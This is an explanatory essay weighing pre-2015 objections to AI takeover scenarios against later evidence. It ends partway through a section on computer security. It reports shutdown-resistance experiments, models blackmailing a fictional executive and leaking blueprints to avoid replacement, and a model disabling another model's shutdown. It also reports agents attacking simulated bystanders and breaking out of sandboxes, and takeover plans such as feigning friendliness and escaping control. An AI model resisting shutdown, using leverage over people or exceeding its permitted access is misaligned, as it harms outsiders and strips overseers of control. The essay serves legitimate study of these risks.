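# Early Objections to AI Takeover and the Evidence Since

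## The takeover story before 2015 and the people who doubted it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over the world against humanity's wishes. The idea is old in fiction, but serious argument about it developed mostly in the 2000s, around the Singularity Institute, a small American charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and LessWrong, a community blog where many of the institute's supporters wrote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

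Before 2015, nobody debating AI takeover had a system to test. The AI of the day planned driving routes, played chess and answered quiz questions, so both sides argued from analogies with animals, ancient empires and the history of science. People who doubted that an AI could take power had to say which step in the story would fail, and a few gave concrete answers. They said that an AI would need slow experiments, that it could not get enough computing power, that it would make a fatal mistake, or that people would notice.

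### The scenarios

Kevin Kelly, in *Thinkism* (2008), quoted a very fast version of the takeover story to attack it. In it, an AI more intelligent than any human absorbs all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves protein folding for artificial proteins, so it can predict the shape a chain of amino acids will take and design chains that fold into useful shapes. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make custom proteins. The proteins arrive by FedEx two days later. When mixed together, they assemble themselves into a microscopic device, controlled by sound, that can build more advanced devices.

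All this takes about three days. The AI has no body and owns no factory, so it pays people to do the physical work, and they don't know what they are making. The scenario leaves out who opens the parcel and mixes the contents, presumably someone the AI has paid or persuaded.

Bostrom's version has four phases rather than a timetable. Katja Grace (2014) summarised them in *Superintelligence 8*, written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In the "pre-criticality" phase, researchers build a seed AI, an early system that becomes increasingly able to help improve itself. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI does most of that work, so that each gain speeds the next. By the end of this phase, it may have acquired any strategic skills it lacked. In the covert preparation phase, the AI forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly towards people and escapes their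 control if it needs to. In the overt implementation phase, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing humans first to remove opposition.

Bostrom also named six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI with such a plan. Intelligence amplification lets it improve its own mind, and strategizing lets it reach distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation lets it win support and talk its way out of confinement. Hacking gives it hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research yields weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity pays for the rest. An AI would not have to start with all six, since one that was very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, so a program would need to do more than hack better than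 any living person to have the hacking superpower.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bostrom set a much lower bar for capability. He concluded that an agent with humanity's level of intelligence could eventually take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful about risks to its own survival, internally coordinated and free of opponents. Most of the doubters did not dispute this, but they doubted that an AI could reach the point of having no opponents.

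A slower takeover story that relied on much less technology came out of LessWrong in 2012. Alexander Kruel, one of the site's most persistent sceptics, had posted an interview with a doctoral student named Abram Demski, and commenters on it (the 2012 thread, from here on) argued about whether an AI could take over the internet. Viliam Bur imagined an AI with the abilities of a smart human that breaks into ordinary PCs, writes to people under many false identities, takes money from bank accounts, and has a few recruits set up a company and buy property in its name. It would need one unguarded internet connection. Another commenter, loup-vaillant, found this far more probable than an overnight explosion of intelligence and nearly as frightening. The AI would only need to match roughly the 90th percentile of humans in the relevant fields and be able to copy itself. It would not need nanotechnology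 or the ability to rewrite itself.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, readers of Bostrom's chapter proposed an even narrower route. An AI would only trade shares, but so well that it ended up holding a large part of the world's wealth. Another reader answered that the world would close its stock markets for good rather than let one trader become so dominant.

Several of the objections concern the three-day timetable or the self-assembling proteins in the fast version. These objections could be entirely correct without weakening Viliam Bur's slower version.

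### The doubters

Few of these people thought that human-level AI was impossible. Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, thought nothing in physics or the human mind ruled out a machine smarter than people. He thought one might well appear before 2045, and bet that it would come from Google. But he wrote that "not much" would happen the next day, because he thought most problems can't be solved without experiments, however much thought goes into them.

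The economist Robin Hanson spent much of late 2008 debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to stay spread across many competing projects. Their book of those posts also contains the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011.

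Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu and described himself as an outsider to computer science, made the longest list of objections. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (Kruel, 2011) argued that each gain in intelligence might be harder to achieve than the last, and that an AI without advanced nanotechnology would depend on human suppliers who would soon grow suspicious. A few months later, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (Kruel, 2012) recast his doubts as numbered premises that all had to be true together. Kruel also asked researchers a standard set of questions, and *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* lists the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman among those he interviewed.

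Kruel's two main allies in the 2012 thread were Demski and a commenter called asr. Demski gave even odds that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2027, but put the chance of human extinction from a badly built one at about one in a thousand. Asr argued from computer security, and thought the period in which an AI could seize the world's computers was already ending. Viliam Bur, loup-vaillant, Vladimir Nesov and jimrandomh took the other side and wrote most of the replies made at the time.

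Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. One of his reasons was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool, which gives answers and waits for a person to act, and an agent, which takes actions itself in pursuit of a goal. His views later changed a great deal, and ten years on he argued in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could overpower humanity even without superintelligence.

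Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in October 2014 in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). He called its opening chapters the best survey he had seen of the paths to superhuman intelligence, but rejected most of what followed. He still accepted that a general AI could be dangerous, and did not object to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence.

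Set beside the steps that a takeover requires, the objections line up as follows.

| Step in a takeover | Objection before 2015 | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues goals of its own | Software normally works as a tool, and industry will mostly build tools | Karnofsky, Demski |
| It breaks into computers | Correctly written software stays secure however clever the attacker | asr |
| It gathers computing power and money | Far greater intelligence needs far more hardware, and money is hard to turn into a working company unseen | Demski, Kruel |
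| It persuades and recruits people | Social skill takes long practice with people | Kruel |
| It invents decisive technology | Experiments take calendar time and large apparatus | Kelly, Kruel |
| It improves itself and pulls far ahead | Returns diminish, and rivals of similar ability will exist | Kruel, Hanson, Demski |
| It carries out a long plan without a fatal mistake | The world is messy, and too many conditions must hold at once | asr, Kruel |
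| It stays hidden until nobody can stop it | Its makers can inspect it, and can build in an off switch it cannot reach | Kruel, Davis |

A takeover would not necessarily require every step. An AI that cannot break into computers might rent them, as Nesov pointed out in the 2012 thread, and one that earns enough money may not need to invent anything. An objection can therefore be right about one step without ruling out other routes to takeover. Success at one step also doesn't show that an AI can manage the others.

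### Whether more intelligence means more power

Davis also had a broader doubt that applies to every row of the table. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over the physical world, and that a machine far more intelligent than humans might gain a similar advantage over them. Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size before humans had no such effect. Bostrom expected the relation of a superintelligence to people to be like that of people to mice. Davis asked, "What if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants don't rule over mice, even though their brains are far bigger.

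He was also unimpressed by speed, because a slower machine can do everything a machine ten times as fast can do, given ten times as long. He thought Bostrom had gone from assuming great intelligence to assuming something close to omnipotence, a mind that could outwit eight billion people who were all trying to stop it.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply published in February 2015, begins by objecting that Bostrom's claims were weaker than the ones Davis attacked. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent, and an AI would need no more than that over humans. The main argument is about speed, since Bostrom had noted that transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Suppose a small community of AI scientists had no advantage over human scientists except a millionfold speedup. They would do about 115 years of thinking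 in an hour, 2,700 years in a day, and 250,000 years in three months. Saving time on that scale is the power that worried Bostrom. However, a footnote concedes that if a breakthrough first requires building a massive particle accelerator, the resources for building it may limit the AI more than its speed of thought, and monitoring and regulation would be easier. MIRI did not answer this objection, which is the same as Kelly's.

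Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Davis's elephant is a fair counterexample if the word means brain size or processing speed. But MIRI read Bostrom as meaning the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future. In that sense, more intelligence means more power almost by definition, and the question is whether engineers can build a machine with much more of that ability. Davis could accept this definition and still ask for evidence that a faster or bigger machine would be more intelligent in that sense.

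The human case does not settle the matter either. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter suggested that what set humans apart might be a narrower ability to store and pass on information, rather than general intelligence. Another argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer in power to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet, and that changes in human intelligence could not explain the rise since then. A third replied that Stone Age humans had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. On the first two views, an AI's power would depend on how well it could absorb and use what humanity has already written down and built. That ability differs from raw intelligence, but it is not obviously harder for a computer.

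### What counts as a test

The doubters made different kinds of claims, which have to be tested in different ways. Some claimed that something was impossible. Kelly wrote that no intelligence, however super, could work out how the human body functions simply by reading the existing scientific literature and thinking. One clear counterexample would refute that, but only if it met his conditions. An AI that read the literature and then ran five years of experiments would be doing what he said it must. Others made forecasts with a date. In 2012 asr was willing to bet that within ten years most systems would no longer be open to remote attack without some action by their users. Those ten years have passed, so that forecast can now be checked. Demski's estimate of one in a thousand is harder to check, because nearly everyone would expect no extinction so far whether the risk was one in a thousand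 or one in three. Only the reasons behind the estimate can be tested.

Four verdicts cover the ways in which an early objection can now stand:

- *Contradicted*: an AI system has done what the objector said it could not do, or events have gone the way the objector ruled out.
- *Weakened*: part of the objection has fallen, or an AI has done the thing under easier conditions than a takeover would present.
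- *Upheld so far*: evidence exists that could have gone against the objection, and up to December 2026 it agrees with the objector.
- *Untested*: nobody has evidence that could tell either way, often because a fair test would need a far more capable AI or an unacceptable risk.

Davis's general doubt is untested in the form he gave it. As he said, nobody has a useful measure of intelligence that applies across animals, let alone one that puts elephants, people and programs on a single scale. Researchers can only test parts of it, by checking whether more capable models get further at hacking, earning money, persuading people or inventing things.

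The evidence for such tests comes in several kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Researchers can repeat it cheaply and compare one year's models with the next, but its tasks are more clearly defined than real-world ones, and usually no one is working against the model. A model may also have seen the answers in its training data. In an experiment with human participants, researchers assign some people to deal with an AI and others to a comparison group, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the AI. This is the natural way to study persuasion. However, the participants are volunteers, the stakes are low, and no ethics board would approve trying to recruit them into a real crime.

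Real incidents, in which an AI does harm or breaks its limits outside any planned test, have the realism that experiments lack. But they have no comparison group, and outsiders often depend on the account of the company involved. They are also a biased sample for judging how often such behavior is detected, because unnoticed incidents are never recorded. The last kind of evidence is ordinary deployment, meaning the everyday use of AI by people and firms. It provides little evidence about what an AI would do against determined opposition, but on some questions no laboratory can replace it. For example, Karnofsky expected developers to run advanced AI as a tool by default. That was a claim about people's choices, so the evidence is the products they went on to build and buy.

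A present model's success at a task disproves the claim that no AI could do it, but a failure doesn't prove that claim, because a stronger model might succeed, as might the same model with better tools or more time. In 2011, for example, Kruel argued that an AI could not quickly teach itself new skills, and asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess "starting with nothing but the rules". The question was reasonable, since chess programs had relied on human knowledge of the game for decades. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and within hours was stronger than the best conventional program. A later commenter on Kruel's post pointed out that such an algorithm had now been seen.

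An AI success contradicts an objection only if it matches the objection's conditions as well as its subject. AlphaZero could play itself millions of times inside a computer, and the rules determined the result of every game. Kruel was using chess to support a larger point about skills such as manipulating people, where practice needs real people and the feedback is slow and ambiguous. AlphaZero invalidated his chess example but did not settle the larger point.

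The asymmetry favours those who told the takeover story, and some of the doubters objected to that at the time. Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute's arguments were too vague to permit a tight rebuttal, and Kruel thought that most of them were appealing because they were vague. Their objection was reasonable, since no number of failures by present AIs can refute the claim that some future AI could succeed. Bostrom's phase of covert preparation makes the story even harder to test, because people would see a well-behaved AI if the story were wrong, but also if it were right and the AI were still preparing in secret.

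Still, an objection can gain support before every future model has been tried. Kelly's argument rests on how long cells take to grow and respond, which biologists can measure without AI, and which limits the speed of an experiment no matter who runs it. Repeated failures also provide some evidence. If models don't improve at one step during five years of rapid progress at everything else, that is a reason to think the doubters had found a real obstacle, though later results could change that conclusion.

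## Whether an AI would act on its own account

Every takeover scenario needs an AI that does something nobody asked it to do. Karnofsky and Kruel both thought the Singularity Institute had taken this for granted. Karnofsky expected people to use advanced AI mostly for advice. Kruel thought that even an AI that could act would have no reason to protect itself or gather resources unless its designers gave it one.

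### Tools and agents

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It scores many routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the user can change or ignore. It plans routes far better than a person can, but it has no reason to trick anyone into taking one. A LessWrong user soon reposted this part of his critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, so that readers could argue about it separately.

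Karnofsky defined tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a set of data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, including the action and its probable consequences, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky wrote that programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all modern software, so anyone able to build the agent could also build the tool by replacing the instructions to execute the action with instructions to display it. He argued that such a tool would not need to be confined, unlike the "Oracle AI" that the institute had discussed, which was a confined agent.

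He concluded that the tool should be "our default picture" of how general AI would work. Some people had already told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that a programmer who did this would be acting out of greed and ignoring conventional wisdom about safety. A theory of friendly AI would not help, because such people wouldn't stop to use it, so the remedy would be security measures against them.

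Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a superhuman tool would be less safe than it sounds because showing people its plan is not a trivial step. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers could require plans that people understand, but then the program would be choosing its output partly for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how this could go wrong from Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program accurately reports that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

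Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. A computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate its memory, and a car doesn't suggest a new fuel mix to the driver. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that consults them, but he thought most software acts without asking because getting human advice would be impractical or add too little.

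This disagreement was partly a forecast, and developers have since settled that part by building agents. A language model only produces text, and a chatbot's user decides what to do with it. To make an agent, a developer adds a program that looks for commands in the text, runs them, returns the results to the model and repeats until the task is finished. Karnofsky was right that producing an answer and acting on it are separate steps. But this separation also made it easy to turn tools into agents, as commenters under the reposted objection had expected. One wrote that the technology for a general tool would also be the technology for a general agent, and that demand for agents would not fall.

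Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a program's files, edit them, run the tests and correct their own mistakes. They can now work on one job for a long time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had 177,000 agent tools to analyze when it studied what agents were doing in early 2026.

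Companies have also given agents to the general public. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026). People can set up an account without trusting the agent with their bank card, and plenty still use AI as Karnofsky pictured, by asking a question and reading the answer. Even so, his default picture is *contradicted*, because the leading developers build agents and advertise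 them.

Greed and racing may have played a part in giving AI systems autonomy, but convenience explains much of it. A coding agent can run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and a person who had to approve each one would save little time. Karnofsky had himself described how a tool might gain autonomy for collecting data. People would let it skip human review of certain steps once it had proved reliable at them. Users of coding agents often relax review in the same way.

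As a safety feature, his tool was also supposed to list the options it had considered, with a score for each. Today's language models, in either mode, hold no such list that their makers can print out. They can write out their reasoning, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### Staying on as a means to an end

Kruel questioned whether an AI would ever go beyond acting on its user's account, as an agent does when it books flights. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he considered the standard example of an AI that takes over the universe because its goal is to make paperclips. Its creators, he wrote, would have to be skilled enough to build something that powerful and yet forget to set any limits on time, space and energy. He also thought an AI would protect itself only if someone explicitly programmed it to. Otherwise it could maximize paperclips for as long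 as it was running and be indifferent to being turned off.

Kruel also argued that if Apple built a machine to answer questions, it would want to serve many customers, so it would not let the machine spend unlimited resources checking that 1+1 is 2. A sensibly designed machine would give an answer that was probably within 2 or 3% of the best one and move on.

The reply relies on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Suppose an agent picks whichever action makes its goal most likely, and the goal has a 90% chance of success if the agent keeps running and a 10% chance if someone switches it off. Preventing the shutdown then raises its chance of success by 80 percentage points, whether the goal is making paperclips or curing malaria. The agent doesn't need to fear death or be programmed to survive. The same reasoning applies to money, computing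 power and access to other machines, since most goals are easier to reach with more of them. Steve Omohundro set out an early version of this argument in 2008. Karnofsky complained that Omohundro had assumed an AI would have goals and act on them, but companies now sell AI systems that fit that description.

Kruel's limits weaken this argument. An agent that has to make a hundred paperclips by Friday gains nothing by running past Friday, but it still has a reason to keep running until then. A limit on its resources helps only if the agent treats the limit as part of the goal. If the agent treats it as an obstacle, then by the reasoning above it has a motive to get around it.

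Both sides in 2012 pictured an AI whose programmers write down its goal. Today's developers train a model on a huge amount of human text, then reward it for useful and acceptable behavior, and a user later tells it in ordinary words what to do. Developers don't program in an attitude toward being switched off, so researchers can't settle the argument by reading the design and have had to test how models respond when faced with shutdown.

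### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran the best-known tests of this kind in 2025. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, which reports a later replication, describes the set-up. A model works at a command line inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. It has to request and solve a short series of arithmetic problems one at a time, then submit all the answers. After a few problems, a message warns that the machine will shut down when the model requests the next one. The model can request it anyway and be shut down with its task unfinished, or it can interfere with the shutdown script, for instance by rewriting it.

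Some models interfered with a shutdown even when instructed to allow it. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 23.4% of Palisade's runs with that instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Palisade then told models, in much stricter wording, that they must allow the shutdown and that this took priority over any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that the stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but didn't end it, and that the resistance rate of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%.

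A team at Google DeepMind doubted that these models were trying to survive. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro a thousand times under each of several conditions. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so a model that looked around before obeying counted as a failure.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
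|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

With the same clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting shutdown, over 500 runs. When Gemini had failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The DeepMind team concluded that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, and that the test was too sensitive to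 wording to reveal a survival drive.

The BlueDot participant got similar results with o4-mini on a smaller scale. The model interfered in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind-style prompts, though zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

But ambiguity does not explain all of the resistance. Palisade's strict wording left little doubt about priorities, and DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most. DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than the prompts DeepMind had written. The outcome depends on details of phrasing that an ordinary user would have no reason to think about.

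In the comments below DeepMind's post, a critic argued that the team had explained the behavior without making it any less worrying. The critic said the models resisted shutdown because it would stop them from finishing their task, which is what the instrumental-goals argument predicts. A member of the team replied that protecting one assigned task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and he thought the first was enough to explain the results. The critic saw no real difference, since a more capable model would notice that staying on helps with more and more tasks.

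In DeepMind's last condition, after Gemini had submitted its answers, it let the machine shut down every time. That counts against a general wish to survive, but the instrumental argument predicts the same result, because a model has no reason to stay on once its task is finished. The result also supports Kruel, since his limits seem to work when the task has a clear end. But his literal claim is contradicted, because some of these models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even though nobody had programmed them to care about being switched off.

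### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) reported more dramatic tests, in which models could harm people to avoid being replaced. Each of 16 models from several developers played "Alex", an AI that monitors a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex learns from the emails that a newer model will replace it later that day, and that the executive responsible for the replacement is having an affair. In a related scenario, a rival company asks the model for confidential defense blueprints.

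Anthropic varied two possible motives: a threat to replace the model, and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans. In most runs with a conflict, the model's goal was to serve American interests, but the company was moving towards a global outlook. The researchers ran each combination 100 times per model. These are the rates for six of the models.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking blueprints: goal conflict only |
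|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When neither the threat nor the conflict was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. So the threat and the conflict caused the harmful behavior, and the models were not looking for chances to do harm. The models' written reasoning often included a statement that the action was unethical, followed by a recommendation to take it.

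The results in the middle column are the hardest to reconcile with Kruel's objection. In those runs, Anthropic gave the model no goal to protect and told it through the emails that its replacement had exactly the same priorities. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing, as one would expect if it had only been protecting its assigned goal, but Claude Opus 4's behavior hardly changed. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that removing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well, or they distrusted what the executive said about the replacement. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes but could not separate them.

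These scenarios are very contrived, as Anthropic acknowledged. The researchers deliberately closed off the decent options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more. They did not do this for the other companies' models, which mostly misbehaved anyway. The rates describe what models do when they have few acceptable options, so they can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave in real workplaces. Anthropic knew of no case in real use at the time.

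A common criticism is that the models were role-playing. An inbox that contains an affair, a deadline and little else reads like the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on human stories may simply continue it. Anthropic found some evidence against this when it asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. If it had been playing along with a fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it stated that it was in a test. But a model's statement does not prove what it believes, and the runs in which it stated that the situation was real may have differed in other ways.

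The LessWrong post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* applies DeepMind's explanation to the blackmail tests as well. Anthropic had tried adding plain prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage. These prohibitions cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%. But Anthropic did not rank them above the assigned goal, the change that worked for DeepMind, so a fair test of the ambiguity explanation would add that ranking. Still, a person explicitly told not to use affairs as leverage would not usually need to ask whether that ban outranked a mission statement.

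Later experiments give mixed evidence. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports another Google DeepMind study, in which sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompts no longer included language stressing the importance of the goal. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in real prompts. The article also covers experiments at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz on whether models protect each other. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress goals at all. Google's Gemini 3 Flash nonetheless disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of friendly interaction.

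The instrumental argument doesn't obviously predict that result, because saving another model doesn't help with the task. The model may have been imitating the loyalty between colleagues that is common in its training text. If so, models can pick up motives that no programmer specified and that their goals don't require, which makes them quite different from the AI Kruel had in mind.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

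*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated tests from September 2026 that the UK's AISI ran before OpenAI released the model. The prompt asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and the scenario included no affair or threat of replacement. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the tasks were hard, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be available. AISI tested whether the model would stay within the exercise or attack outsiders who had nothing to do with it. Language models simulated everything around GPT-6 Astra, so no real system was at risk, and AISI turned off the filters that would normally block such activity.

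In a supply-chain attack, an intruder plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), a note by a German security consultancy, reports a rate of 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

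Agents routinely have difficult assignments and internet access, so this result is more relevant to ordinary use than the blackmail tests are. AISI also had a real case to imitate. During the institute's own testing that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders in 9 of 43 runs, by Anthropic's count in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

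AISI designed the simulations to give Astra an opportunity to attack, so the rate doesn't mean that it attacks someone in three out of ten ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra tended to break security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own alignment tests. Both findings can be true, because a model may break fewer rules on average and still go further than its predecessor when it is stuck on a hard problem and has the skill to get past it with an attack.

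Developers can apparently reduce this behavior a great deal. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported Anthropic's results from a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched only five months before Mythos 5.2. Part of the drop could reflect a better sense of when someone is watching, because Anthropic's audits linked suspicion of a test to the newer model's choices in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes that figure as hard to interpret.

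Kruel's claim that any sensible design for an advanced AI would inevitably include limits is *weakened*. Anthropic launched a model that crossed the boundary in more than a third of test scenarios, and had to find and correct the problem afterward. Designers do set limits, though, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that they can get a model to respect most of them.

### Finishing a task and wanting power

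Nearly all the misconduct in these tests served a goal that someone had given the model. Gemini took steps to get its arithmetic submitted and gave up control of the machine afterwards. Astra attacked bystanders to complete an evaluation. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* quotes Anthropic's description of similar conduct in an earlier model as "goal-directed but insufficiently obedient". On that reading, the model pursues what the user asked for but treats some of the rules around the task as obstacles.

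An AI that wanted power for its own sake would collect access or money that its tasks did not need and keep them after the tasks were over, across unrelated jobs for different users. None of these tests found that pattern, though some could have found a hint of it. In Anthropic's control runs, the models could have exploited an affair but did not. The blackmail in the threat-only runs comes closest to an exception, but there the models were trying to keep a position they already had.

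Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a related distinction between misconduct the company already knows about and "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", a serious fault that would affect a model's behavior everywhere and that testing has missed. It rates the expected harm from the known kind as low and the existence of the unknown kind as very unlikely. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of the incidents in cybersecurity testing. Anthropic was judging its own products, though this revision went against its interest.

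The objection that an AI would not seek power as an end in itself is therefore *upheld so far*, for motives that show up in behavior. But the argument from instrumental goals never depended on such a motive. A model that breaks rules to finish an assignment could in principle do great damage if the assignment were large enough. The risk is limited at present partly because most assignments are small and come to an end. Models given the open-ended goal of serving American interests leaked blueprints and resorted to blackmail, while the three models that DeepMind tested on a short arithmetic quiz with clear priorities showed no resistance. Those experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that open-ended goals were the cause. Researchers could check by giving one model the same work with and without a natural stopping point. Whether a model with an open-ended goal and months to pursue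 it would start gathering resources that nobody had offered is *untested*.

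## Whether computers would be too secure to break into

A model willing to attack outsiders can do little harm if their computers resist it. In the 2012 thread, the commenter asr predicted that most computers would soon resist such attacks. He argued that intelligence helps an attacker find mistakes in a program, but that even a superhuman attacker can't find mistakes in a program that has none. A secure operating system, he wrote, would stay secure "no matter how smart the attacker is". He therefore rejected the common view of computer security as an arms race that the smarter side always wins.

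### A bet with a date

This principle alone says nothing about the computers people actually use. To get from one to the other, asr needed several more claims, and any of them could fail while the rest held:

1. People can write provably correct programs without superhuman skill. Researchers had already built verified operating systems and compilers as prototypes.
2. Industry will adopt them. He expected the generation of operating systems after next to have its security-critical parts verified. His ten-year bet against remote exploits belongs here too. (An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to make a computer do what its owner did not allow, and a remote one works over a network.)
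3. An AI that attacks computers in bulk will be conspicuous. Each exploit works only on some machines, so the attacker has to try it on many others, and defenders already ran decoy machines and sensors that recorded such attempts.
4. Defenders will have powerful software as well. People with proof systems and better programming tools would be able to build secure networks before any AI became dangerous.

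He expected that within 10 to 15 years, by some time between 2022 and 2027, an AI would no longer be able to seize the world's computers. The bet on remote exploits reached its deadline in 2022.

Nesov accepted that secure software was possible in principle but doubted that it would become reliable in practice anytime soon. He thought that careless users would still let attackers in, and that an AI would not need most of the world's computers. If it could run on captured machines at all, it might survive on a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Another commenter pointed out that dozens of individuals had already hijacked huge numbers of PCs without an AI's help. Such an AI could even be visible, as long as it was similar enough to the malware that was already everywhere.

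Kruel saw no reason to assume that an AI could become an expert in computer security, which it would have to do before it could break into anything.

### Old flaws in common software

Software did not develop as asr expected. By 2022 a few products contained small verified components, such as the cryptographic code in the Firefox browser, but no major operating system had a verified core. In December 2021 security teams around the world rushed to fix Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java component that let outsiders run their own code on servers without any action by a user.

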